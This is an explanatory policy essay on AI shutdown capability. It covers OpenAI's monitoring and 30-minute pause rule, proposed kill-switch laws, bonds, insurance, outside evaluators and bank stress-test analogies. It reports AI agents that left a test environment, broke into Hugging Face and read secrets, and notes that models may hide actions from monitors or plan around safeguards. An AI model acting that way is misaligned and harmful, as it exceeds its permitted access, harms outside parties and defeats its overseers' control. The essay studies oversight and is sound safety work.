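OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule after the July incident, as the last step in a longer process. Software monitors a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, more powerful AI monitors investigate. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem within the next 30 minutes.

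The pause could come as late as about an hour after the system first identified the concern, plus the time the stop itself takes. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit from the first alarm would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alarm came from a different monitoring tool, and nobody had classed it as an emergency. The rule helps only if the right kind of alert reaches the right people and is classed correctly.

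The rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders established that the alarm was real but then judged that the activity didn't justify stopping the evaluation. Under the new rule, a real alert in the most severe class leads to a pause. The people on call don't have to decide whether it is serious enough, which is probably the rule's greatest benefit. But someone still has to decide in advance which alerts belong in that class, and a company could define it narrowly to avoid inconvenient pauses.

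OpenAI applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. From 7 August it extended the requirement to every internal or external use of Astra with tools. The word "expected" leaves some room for exceptions, and OpenAI has not said what happens to a team that fails to pause.

OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter of 2 September that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the goal was a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that the process still depended on people. OpenAI was also working on a simpler version that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond quickly. Digital Trends noted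 that Congress might eventually require such a mechanism, since a July bill would make developers of powerful systems maintain the ability to shut them down.

Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while someone wakes up, logs in and reads the alert, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments a month, one of which is dangerous. Its monitor always catches the dangerous one but also flags one in a thousand harmless ones, so it raises about ten false alarms for each real one. Stopping ten harmless experiments a month is worth it to catch the dangerous one, so automatic shutdown makes sense for research. For a model that hospitals use, ten needless shutdowns a month would be unacceptable, and the company would need either a much more accurate monitor or a milder automatic response, such as cutting off the agent's tools.

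Automation may also help with habituation, because people who have dismissed ten false alarms in a row are likely to give the eleventh less attention, even if it is real. OpenAI's rule partly guards against this by requiring a conclusive finding, but staff under pressure may start to accept weaker evidence as conclusive. If OpenAI published how many severe alerts it received, how many led to a pause and how many dismissed alerts later proved real, outsiders could see whether this was happening.

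### The startup whose kill switch reportedly failed

In an October article on AI companies' disaster planning, Tom's Hardware said that a startup had to pause testing because a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. This is very weak evidence, because the article covers the incident in one sentence and doesn't give the startup's name, the date or a source.

If the story is true, its importance depends on missing details. The cause might have been an ordinary engineering fault, which a live test should find. It would be much more worrying if the agent had interfered with the switch. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July is better evidence that shutdowns can be incomplete, because OpenAI itself described the mistake and gave the date.

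### Do the pauses show that the promises are real?

OpenAI's supporters could point out that it stopped valuable work twice in three months, though no regulator had ordered it to. It also held back a finished model. Before 2026, nobody knew whether a leading developer would do any of these things while racing its competitors.

A sceptic would answer that OpenAI let the evaluation run in June, when only its own staff knew of the problem, and paused in the summer, after an outside company had suffered a break-in and while lawmakers were demanding answers. Even a company with no real commitment to its promises would probably have paused by then. On this reading, the summer pause shows that OpenAI responds to public pressure, but it gives little reassurance about emergencies the public doesn't know about.

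Bayes' rule can show where the two sides disagree. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI is committed to stopping dangerous activity. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What OpenAI did | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the evaluation run on 27 June | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Paused in the summer, after the break-in | 0.9 | 0.7 | 39% |
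| Paused on 20 September | 0.8 | 0.3 | 63% |

The summer pause changes the outsider's belief very little, but the September one changes it a lot. In September OpenAI paused on the day of the incident, after a model had gained only limited internet access, and did not announce the pause for five days. A company that was pausing for show would probably have announced it immediately. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI was by then under too much scrutiny to risk another incident like the Hugging Face one. If an uncommitted company would also have paused with probability 0.6, the outsider's belief ends up at 46 per cent, slightly lower than it started.

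The September pause deserves more weight than the sceptic gives it. Scrutiny may well have influenced OpenAI, but a company that has learned to stop early because it fears the consequences of stopping late is still more likely to stop early next time, at least while people are watching. OpenAI also responded much faster than in July, when it took five and a half hours to go from an alarm to the first stop and ten days to shut down the last checkpoint. In September it paused far more work within a day.

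Both pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would do the hardest thing, which is to switch off a model that millions of people are using and paying for. OpenAI stopped research, training and internal use, and reported that the July incident had not affected the functioning or availability of its products. Holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra probably cost it some revenue, but no customer had yet built a business on that model.

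The UN panel treats the Hugging Face incident as an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. It warns that preventing a critical incident today offers no assurance that people could control more capable systems, and that safeguards designed now may fail once models can understand and plan around them. For instance, the agents that tested OpenAI's repairs in September were only as capable as the models available then, so a later model might find a way out that they missed.

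## What can oblige a developer to test and to act?

OpenAI paused its work twice in 2026 without an order from any regulator, and it decided itself what to repair before restarting. A company with that freedom can also choose not to pause. Outsiders can make its promises firmer with laws, contracts, or money that the company loses if it breaks its word.

A developer needs to keep its shutdown capability working, which includes testing it, and needs to use it in an emergency. A rule can require one without the other. Shipping law, for instance, requires lifeboats and regular drills, but the captain still decides when to abandon ship. A developer could likewise pass every test and then leave a dangerous model running. Any rule will also be weak if nobody checks compliance, or if breaking it costs the developer less than complying.

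### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, is the American bill that deals most directly with shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Department of Homeland Security would enforce it through CISA, the agency that ran the 2024 exercises with AI companies.

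The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, through an API or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only publishes a model's weights for download would probably not be covered, though the department would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies release their weights.

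Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to maintain four abilities:

- to stop inference;
- to end users' access;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- to shut the system down completely.

The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as throttling or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill doesn't mention halting a training run, which is what OpenAI did in both of its pauses.

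The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The last of these could describe many ordinary malfunctions, so the department would have wide discretion. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This is sensible, because an order that waited for an appeal would be of little use in an emergency.

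After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The bill therefore requires companies to keep a shutdown capability and to use it when the government orders it, but not to test it. Unless it issued an order, the department would not have to verify that a company's shutdown mechanism worked. The department could write tests into its rules, or into the voluntary shutdown standards that it would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill does not require it to.

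A clause about minor violations makes this gap worse. The bill does not count a breach caused by a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a developer never tests its stop order, and in an emergency the order fails to reach two data centres because a credential has expired. On a plain reading, the developer could renew the credential the following week and pay no fine. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since a company that tests its equipment shouldn't be fined for finding a fault. Congress could keep that protection by limiting the grace period to defects found before an emergency.

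The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The lower fine would hurt the smallest companies covered, whose revenue of $500 million a year is only about $1.4 million a day. The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from its models might lose less by defying an order than by obeying it. In the earlier example of time inconsistency, a developer saved $1 billion by carrying on, and it would take 50 days of maximum fines to offset that. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court. This is probably the stronger threat, since a judge can order a shutdown and hold executives in contempt if they ignore it.

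The department has to learn of a danger before it can issue an order. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only about two days. A victim or a journalist might alert the department sooner, but an order prompted by the company's own report would mainly help against dangers that last for weeks.

The bill might not have covered that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",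 and a company's lawyers would surely point to that. Congress could remove the doubt by saying that the exclusion applies only while an AI system stays inside its test environment.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, with no reported amendment. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, he can introduce it again with more influence, since the Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-ranking House post. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which might supply the tests missing from this one.

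### Should the government be able to order a stop?

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch, but the developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted a committee to study the dangers first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The day before the request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of three AI bills, including Kennedy's.

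As Kennedy described it, his bill only requires developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, which would leave the problem of time inconsistency unsolved. The House bill addresses this problem, because a government department doesn't lose revenue when a model goes offline.

The federal government may already have ordered a shutdown without such a law. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. This account comes from the bill's sponsors and supports their case. If it is accurate, the choice is between an improvised power and one with a written procedure, a report to Congress and a right of appeal.

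Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that officials could use the power in time to stop a computer attack. He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that they were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might do only the legal minimum, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". The 15-day reporting period gives some support to his doubt about timing. His warning about a false baseline is strongest against a law without tests, because a company could comply with a mechanism that has never worked. If the law required regular tests with published times, companies would have a reason to beat the minimum, because customers could compare them. H.R. 9917 instead exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests.

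A mistaken shutdown could do serious harm. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill would exclude most such software, but a hospital program built on a covered model would still fail when the model went offline. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly objected that nobody had defined "what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical", and added that criminals could try to steal the switch, fake an order or demand a ransom for it. The bill directs the department to consider backups and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require anyone to check that a hospital's fallback works or that a company can recognise a genuine order, both of which a drill could test.

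Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that shutdown controls would help developers commercially because companies that can stop their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier fields. But if customers already rewarded shutdown controls, developers would have built, tested and advertised them without a law. A law could help by producing test results that customers trust.

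### Other proposals in Washington and California

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies more on outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that developers of the most capable models would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. A new official in the Department of Commerce would license these organisations, which would also assess how companies respond when they detect a risk. These assessments could sensibly require shutdown drills, although the published descriptions of the bill don't mention any.

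Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict AI development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The government could therefore act before any harm occurred, but it would need evidence that the risk was imminent. Developers have found such evidence hard to obtain even for their own models.

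The main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress passed weak federal rules, they would replace stronger state ones. In November Trahan's office circulated a summary of a version that would keep state laws that offer more protection, but it had not yet published the text.

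In September, senators were discussing a less specific plan, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Under a general duty like this, a court might eventually decide that an untested shutdown system was unreasonable. Such a ruling would probably follow a disaster and take years. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

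Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company had held the shutdown drills it promised. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored the auditor would risk only embarrassment.

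California also issued an order in September seeking advice on emergency shutoffs and independent checks. The order doesn't oblige any developer to build or test anything, though a later law could draw on the advice.

### What the law already requires

Europe has the strongest legal power to make a developer act. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, to reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which equals 30 days of the highest daily fine proposed in the American bill H.R. 9917.

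Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report one that causes "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious breach of computer security. The code also calls for light evaluations of a model at set points, for example when its user numbers grow, but these don't test whether the company could switch the model off. The AI Act itself requires a stop button, or something similar, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but this duty had not taken effect by late 2026.

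California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works more indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must include how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require a shutdown drill, but if a developer's framework promises one, the developer is legally required to carry it out. A false statement about compliance can also be a violation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury".

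This approach gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will test a full shutdown every quarter" can break the law by missing a quarter, but a promise to "maintain appropriate response procedures" is hard to violate. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California could fix this by requiring every framework to state publicly how often the developer tests its shutdown, even if the answer is "never", and what happened in the last test.

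New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat offenders. Neither state's penalty would matter much to a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a shutdown, although a public finding that it had broken the law might. Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, which is built around audits. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own plan, but this helps with shutdowns only if the plan covers them.

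China handles AI incidents under its general disaster-management system, which has four phases, from prevention and monitoring to response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Most Western companies' policies do not grade incidents this way. The guidelines also call for companies to prepare for incidents, monitor continuously and review their response afterwards, but they are not binding. Zhang and colleagues propose adding regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and powers to suspend dangerous models.

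China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to write emergency plans and practise them regularly. An AI developer would have to comply if the authorities classed its systems as critical. Chinese regulators have also shown some willingness to intervene. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, though that is easier than stopping a model the public depends on.

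The table compares these measures as they stood in late November 2026. A dash means that no details were available.

| Measure | Status | Keep and test a shutdown | Use it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Keep; no test | On a federal order | Homeland Security, after an order | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, blocked in the Senate | Keep | Company decides | – | – |
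| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Plans for severe risks | On a federal order | Licensed outside assessors | Civil or criminal |
| EU AI Act | In force | Tests of models only | At the Commission's request | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | As the company promises | As the company promises | State authorities | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | As the company promises | As the company promises | State authorities | $3 million for repeat violations |
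| Chinese guidelines | Published, not binding | Recommended preparation | Recommended response | – | None |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls | No duty | Outside auditor | None |

No law in force requires every large AI developer to test its shutdown on a schedule. Banks and trading firms in Europe already have such duties for their own systems, so lawmakers have a precedent.

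### Bonds

Even without a law, a developer can bind itself by depositing money that it will lose if it breaks its promise, much as mining companies in the United States post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. Mengesha proposes bonds or insurance that a developer would forfeit if it failed to act when its declared triggers were met, but he does so in a single sentence, without details.

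The developer would first write down a trigger and a response, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule. It would then deposit the money with a trustee and agree on an independent judge, who would examine the company's records after each severe alert. If the developer had failed to act in time, the trustee would pay the money into a fund for victims.

The bond has to be large enough to outweigh the temptation. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking its promise and q the chance that the judge learns of the breach and can prove it. Then

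smallest effective bond = G / q

If the developer would save $1 billion by carrying on, and a breach has an even chance of being discovered, the bond must be more than $2 billion to deter a breach. Tying up $2 billion at 5 per cent a year would cost the developer $100 million annually, and few companies would do that voluntarily.

A bond that guarantees tests could be far smaller. Skipping a shutdown test might save a developer $1 million, and outsiders would almost certainly notice the omission if an evaluator was due to attend. A bond of slightly more than $1 million would then be enough to deter skipping. So developers could commit to testing fairly cheaply, even if they can't afford a bond for acting in an emergency.

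The main objection to the larger bond is that it could cause mistaken shutdowns. A developer with $2 billion at stake might respond to an alarm it believes to be false by switching off a model that hospitals use. Staff would also be under pressure not to class alerts as severe, since only severe alerts would put the money at risk. The agreement could let an on-call outside expert release the developer from its promise in a particular case, but the expert would have to decide within the same 30 minutes.

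### Insurance

Insurers have made companies test dangerous equipment since the nineteenth century, when some began to inspect the steam boilers they covered. An AI insurer could do the same by making regular shutdown tests a condition of the policy. It would send its own inspector, raise the premium after a poor result and refuse to pay a claim if the developer had skipped a test. The developer would then have a reason to test every year, even when an emergency seemed unlikely.

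However, an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. In the earlier example, where a failed shutdown did $10 billion of harm, the best interval between tests was about 36 days. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would prefer about 115 days. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are very few records of AI disasters, so they might exclude the worst disasters from the policy. Insurance could therefore make developers test more than they do now, but they would still test too little for the largest dangers.

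Insurance also does less to make a developer act. A company whose insurer will pay for most of the damage has less reason to shut down a profitable model. The policy could reduce this problem by requiring the company to pay part of every claim and by excluding harm done after the company ignored its own trigger.

### A registry of emergency plans

An AI emergency may require several organisations to act at once, and each may be relying on the others without having checked with them. A developer's plan might assume that its cloud provider will cut power to a data centre within ten minutes, while the provider's plan requires its lawyers to approve first.

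Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such conflicts in advance. An independent panel would write emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what staff and money they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. The scenarios could be public, but only those involved could see the plans, to keep useful details from attackers.

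Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or the right to bid for government contracts, while those with poor plans could face more audits. Mengesha thinks the registry could start small, with a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. He argues for starting with an imperfect arrangement now rather than waiting for a perfect one, because organisations need time to learn how to work together.

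Mengesha acknowledges the danger that companies will file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out. He also warns that filed plans could create false confidence, and that companies might press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. A tabletop exercise would not expose most of these failures. The authority could reduce the problem by basing its rewards on the results of live tests. For example, a company that claimed it could stop a model in ten minutes would have to do so in front of an inspector before the claim counted.

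### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's. This could help with all three parts of an emergency response. An evaluator with this access can watch alerts arrive and count how many the staff dismiss, attend drills the company doesn't publicize, and notice if a pause covers less than the company says. METR and Redwood could do little of this when they reviewed the Hugging Face incident afterwards.

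Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the commitment a good but incomplete step. Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, which the researchers say works because of three features. The bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. The supervisor can also act directly, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has none of these powers, so the company can listen to the evaluator's concerns without acting on them.

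Many of the doubts about evaluators' independence are about money. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions, and neither company survived the scandal. To avoid this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want all developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire the evaluators, so that a developer could not dismiss an evaluator who had criticised it. But evaluators would still depend on the company for information, and many qualified people have worked for an AI developer or hope to. The proposal would make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have supervised, which would help but would also make recruitment harder.

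Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may have an interest in such arrangements. Their comparison with banks also provides evidence against their case. Switzerland's supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank still collapsed.

### A stop order from outside management

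Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose that somebody who does not report to the chief executive should be able to halt a short, public list of actions. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The company would publish who holds each power and who can override it.

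Those stages could take too long in an emergency, so the proposal allows a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and a quick appeal. It would also require a written record when the supervisor decides not to act. This record is useful because inaction is otherwise hard for outsiders to detect. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue, and outsiders learned of it only weeks later.

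An outsider's incentives can be as distorted as a chief executive's, but in the opposite direction. As an invented example, suppose a two-day stop would cost the developer $200 million and its customers $300 million. If the alarm is real and nobody stops the model, the harm will be $10 billion, of which the developer will bear $2 billion. Stopping makes sense for society if

P(alarm is real) > cost of stopping / harm avoided = $0.5 billion / $10 billion = 5 per cent

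The developer, counting only its own losses, would wait until the chance of disaster reached 10 per cent ($0.2 billion / $2 billion). An official who would be blamed for a disaster but would lose nothing from a needless stop might act on a 1 per cent chance. At that level, 99 stops in 100 would be mistakes, each costing half a billion dollars.

This is a strong reason to limit what an outsider can stop. Halting a training run or an internal experiment doesn't harm customers, so a mistaken stop does much less damage there, and the incidents at OpenAI also began in those settings. For a model that hospitals and banks use, the outsider could be allowed to cut off the agents' tools or throttle the service, while a full shutdown would need a second person's agreement. The independent body should also review needless stops as carefully as missed ones, or its officials will learn that stopping is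 always the safe choice for their careers.

The proposal would begin as a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is weakest when it matters most. A developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. Insurers, investors, cloud companies and customers could discourage this by refusing to deal with a developer that had no outside supervisor. The contract could also require several months' notice of withdrawal, so that a developer could not leave during an emergency.

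Competition is another obstacle because a developer that was the only one to accept an outside stop might fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only after an agreed number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. They expect that a law will still be needed to bind unwilling companies. In the meantime, any developer could publish the name of the person who can order a stop and the date of its last test, or admit that it has never held one.

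## Does testing restore trust after a failure?

After an emergency capacity fails, its owner has to make it work and then persuade people that it works. Deserved trust is the confidence the capacity merits, given how likely it is to work and to be used. Felt trust is the confidence people have in it. An owner can repair the capacity without regaining felt trust, or regain felt trust with an easy test while the fault remains.

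Evidence usually measures either felt trust, as opinion polls and market prices do, or deserved trust, as a realistic test or a real emergency does.

### Three stress tests of banks

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive an imagined recession. Capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, is a standby resource that a bank seldom needs in full. Regulators ran three well-known tests between 2009 and 2011, after the financial crisis destroyed much of the public's confidence in banks.

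| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Published for each bank | Estimated losses and capital needed | Capital and estimated losses | The same, with more detail on loans and government bonds |
| Money behind the result | US Treasury | National governments | National governments |
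| Passed but soon needed rescue | None | Two Irish banks | Dexia, Bankia and others |

GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the American test. The Treasury announced the test on 10 February 2009 and promised capital to any bank that needed it and couldn't raise it privately. More than 150 specialists from three agencies did the work, according to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They published their method on 24 April and the results on 7 May.

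The banks that failed the test could still raise money from investors. Wells Fargo, which needed $13.7 billion, raised $8.6 billion the day after the results, and nine of the ten banks found all the capital they needed by November. The Treasury then closed its capital programme unused. The tenth bank, GMAC, a car-loan company, received $3.8 billion from a different government fund.

The test increased deserved trust because it made banks hold more capital. Across the 19 banks, common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses first, rose by half during 2009, from $412.5 billion to $621.9 billion. It is harder to say whether the regulators had estimated the danger correctly. The banks' loan losses in 2009 were 38 per cent below the pace in the test's bad scenario, but the economy also did better than in that scenario, so nobody found out whether the banks would have survived the recession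 the regulators had imagined.

Felt trust shows up in the price of insurance against a bank's default. GAO gives monthly prices for 12 of the 19 banks, which work out as follows for $10 million of debt:

| Start of month, 2009 | Average yearly cost of insuring $10 million |
|---|---|
| February | $328,000 |
| March | $614,000 |
| April | $589,000 |
| May | $421,000 |
| June | $245,000 |

The price of insurance fell sharply between March and June, but slightly more than half of the fall came before the regulators published any results. Investors may have expected good news, or the published method may have reassured them. But other things also changed that spring. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced more than $1 trillion in additional bond purchases in March, accounting rule-makers relaxed the rules for valuing distressed assets in April, and the recession ended in June. The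 price had also nearly doubled in the month the Treasury announced the test. Some people GAO interviewed thought the three-month wait for results might have made investors more nervous.

The results did give investors new information, however. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares fell at banks with larger capital gaps than investors had expected. The test therefore probably contributed to the recovery in confidence, though nobody can say how much.

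### Why Europe's tests persuaded fewer people

Only seven of 91 banks failed European regulators' stress test in July 2010. *Seven European banks fail tests with $4.5 billion shortfall* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported that this immediately raised concern that the test was too easy. The test assumed large losses, €566 billion over two years, but *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* (Retail Banker International) notes that the results partly depended on continued government support for 38 institutions. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

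The test also left out what investors feared most, a default by a government such as Greece's. It applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, but banks planned to keep most of their government bonds until repayment, so a bank could pass and still be exposed to a default.

The 2011 test was better than its headline result suggests. EBA (2011), the report of the new European Banking Authority, says that 20 banks would have fallen short by a combined €26.8 billion if regulators had counted only the capital banks held at the end of 2010. But regulators also counted the roughly €50 billion that banks raised in the first four months of 2011, and only eight banks failed, by a combined €2.5 billion. The approaching test had made the banks safer, as the American one had, but the public saw another test that almost every bank passed.

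The 2011 EU-wide bank stress test didn't reassure investors. A credit analyst quoted in City A.M.'s *Eight banks fail latest Europe stress test* said more banks needed to fail the test and raise capital. A German bank, Helaba, withdrew at the last moment, according to Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results* (2011). In October the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which had passed comfortably in July, lost its short-term funding and had to be broken up. The test had measured capital but hadn't directly assessed whether a bank could keep borrowing. Spain's Bankia, whose parent had narrowly passed, needed a rescue the following May.

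American regulators knew that the Treasury could fill any gap, which may explain why they were willing to fail more than half of the banks in their test. In Europe, national supervisors did much of the work, and failing their own banks might have forced a financially weak government to find money it didn't have. This gave the supervisors a reason to be lenient, even though they were independent of the banks.

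A simpler explanation is that the American economy was about to recover and Europe's debt crisis was about to get worse. A stricter European test would have identified more weak banks but couldn't have made Greece solvent. Three tests are too few to tell these explanations apart. They do show that publishing more detail isn't enough to restore trust, since the 2011 test was the most detailed of the three.

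### Preparing to borrow from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve has a standing emergency lending program for banks called the discount window. A sound bank can borrow from it at short notice if it pledges collateral, which is property the Fed can keep if the bank doesn't repay. Many banks have long avoided the discount window because they fear that borrowing will make them look weak, a problem economists call stigma.

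In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window but wasn't ready. Gorton, Ross and Ross's *Where Collateral Sleeps* quotes the Federal Reserve's review as finding that the bank had pledged little collateral, had made no test transactions and couldn't move its securities quickly from the institutions that held them. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, hadn't tested its access in years, according to American Banker's *Fed watchers say discount window revamp overdue but tricky*.

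According to Schulhofer-Wohl's *Anticipatory discount window stigma*, a prepared bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve within minutes, but a bank pledging ordinary loans as collateral for the first time may need several weeks because the Fed has to check its records and controls. Better preparation probably wouldn't have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which had deeper problems, but it might have made the failure more orderly.

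Schulhofer-Wohl also describes a form of time inconsistency. A bank's managers may decide not to prepare for a loan they expect never to want. When the bank is about to fail, they want it badly and can't get it. AI developers face the opposite danger of preparing a shutdown and then not wanting to use it.

In July 2023 American regulators told banks that included the discount window in their emergency plans to consider testing it regularly with small loans. "Consider" is a weak word, but more banks did prepare that year:

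| Banks at the end of the year | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,940 | 4,824 |
| Had signed up to borrow | 3,561 | 3,900 |
| Had pledged collateral | 1,739 | 1,996 |

These figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Readiness*, whose table ends in 2023. About 59 per cent of banks still had no collateral in place then, though some may not have been eligible to borrow.

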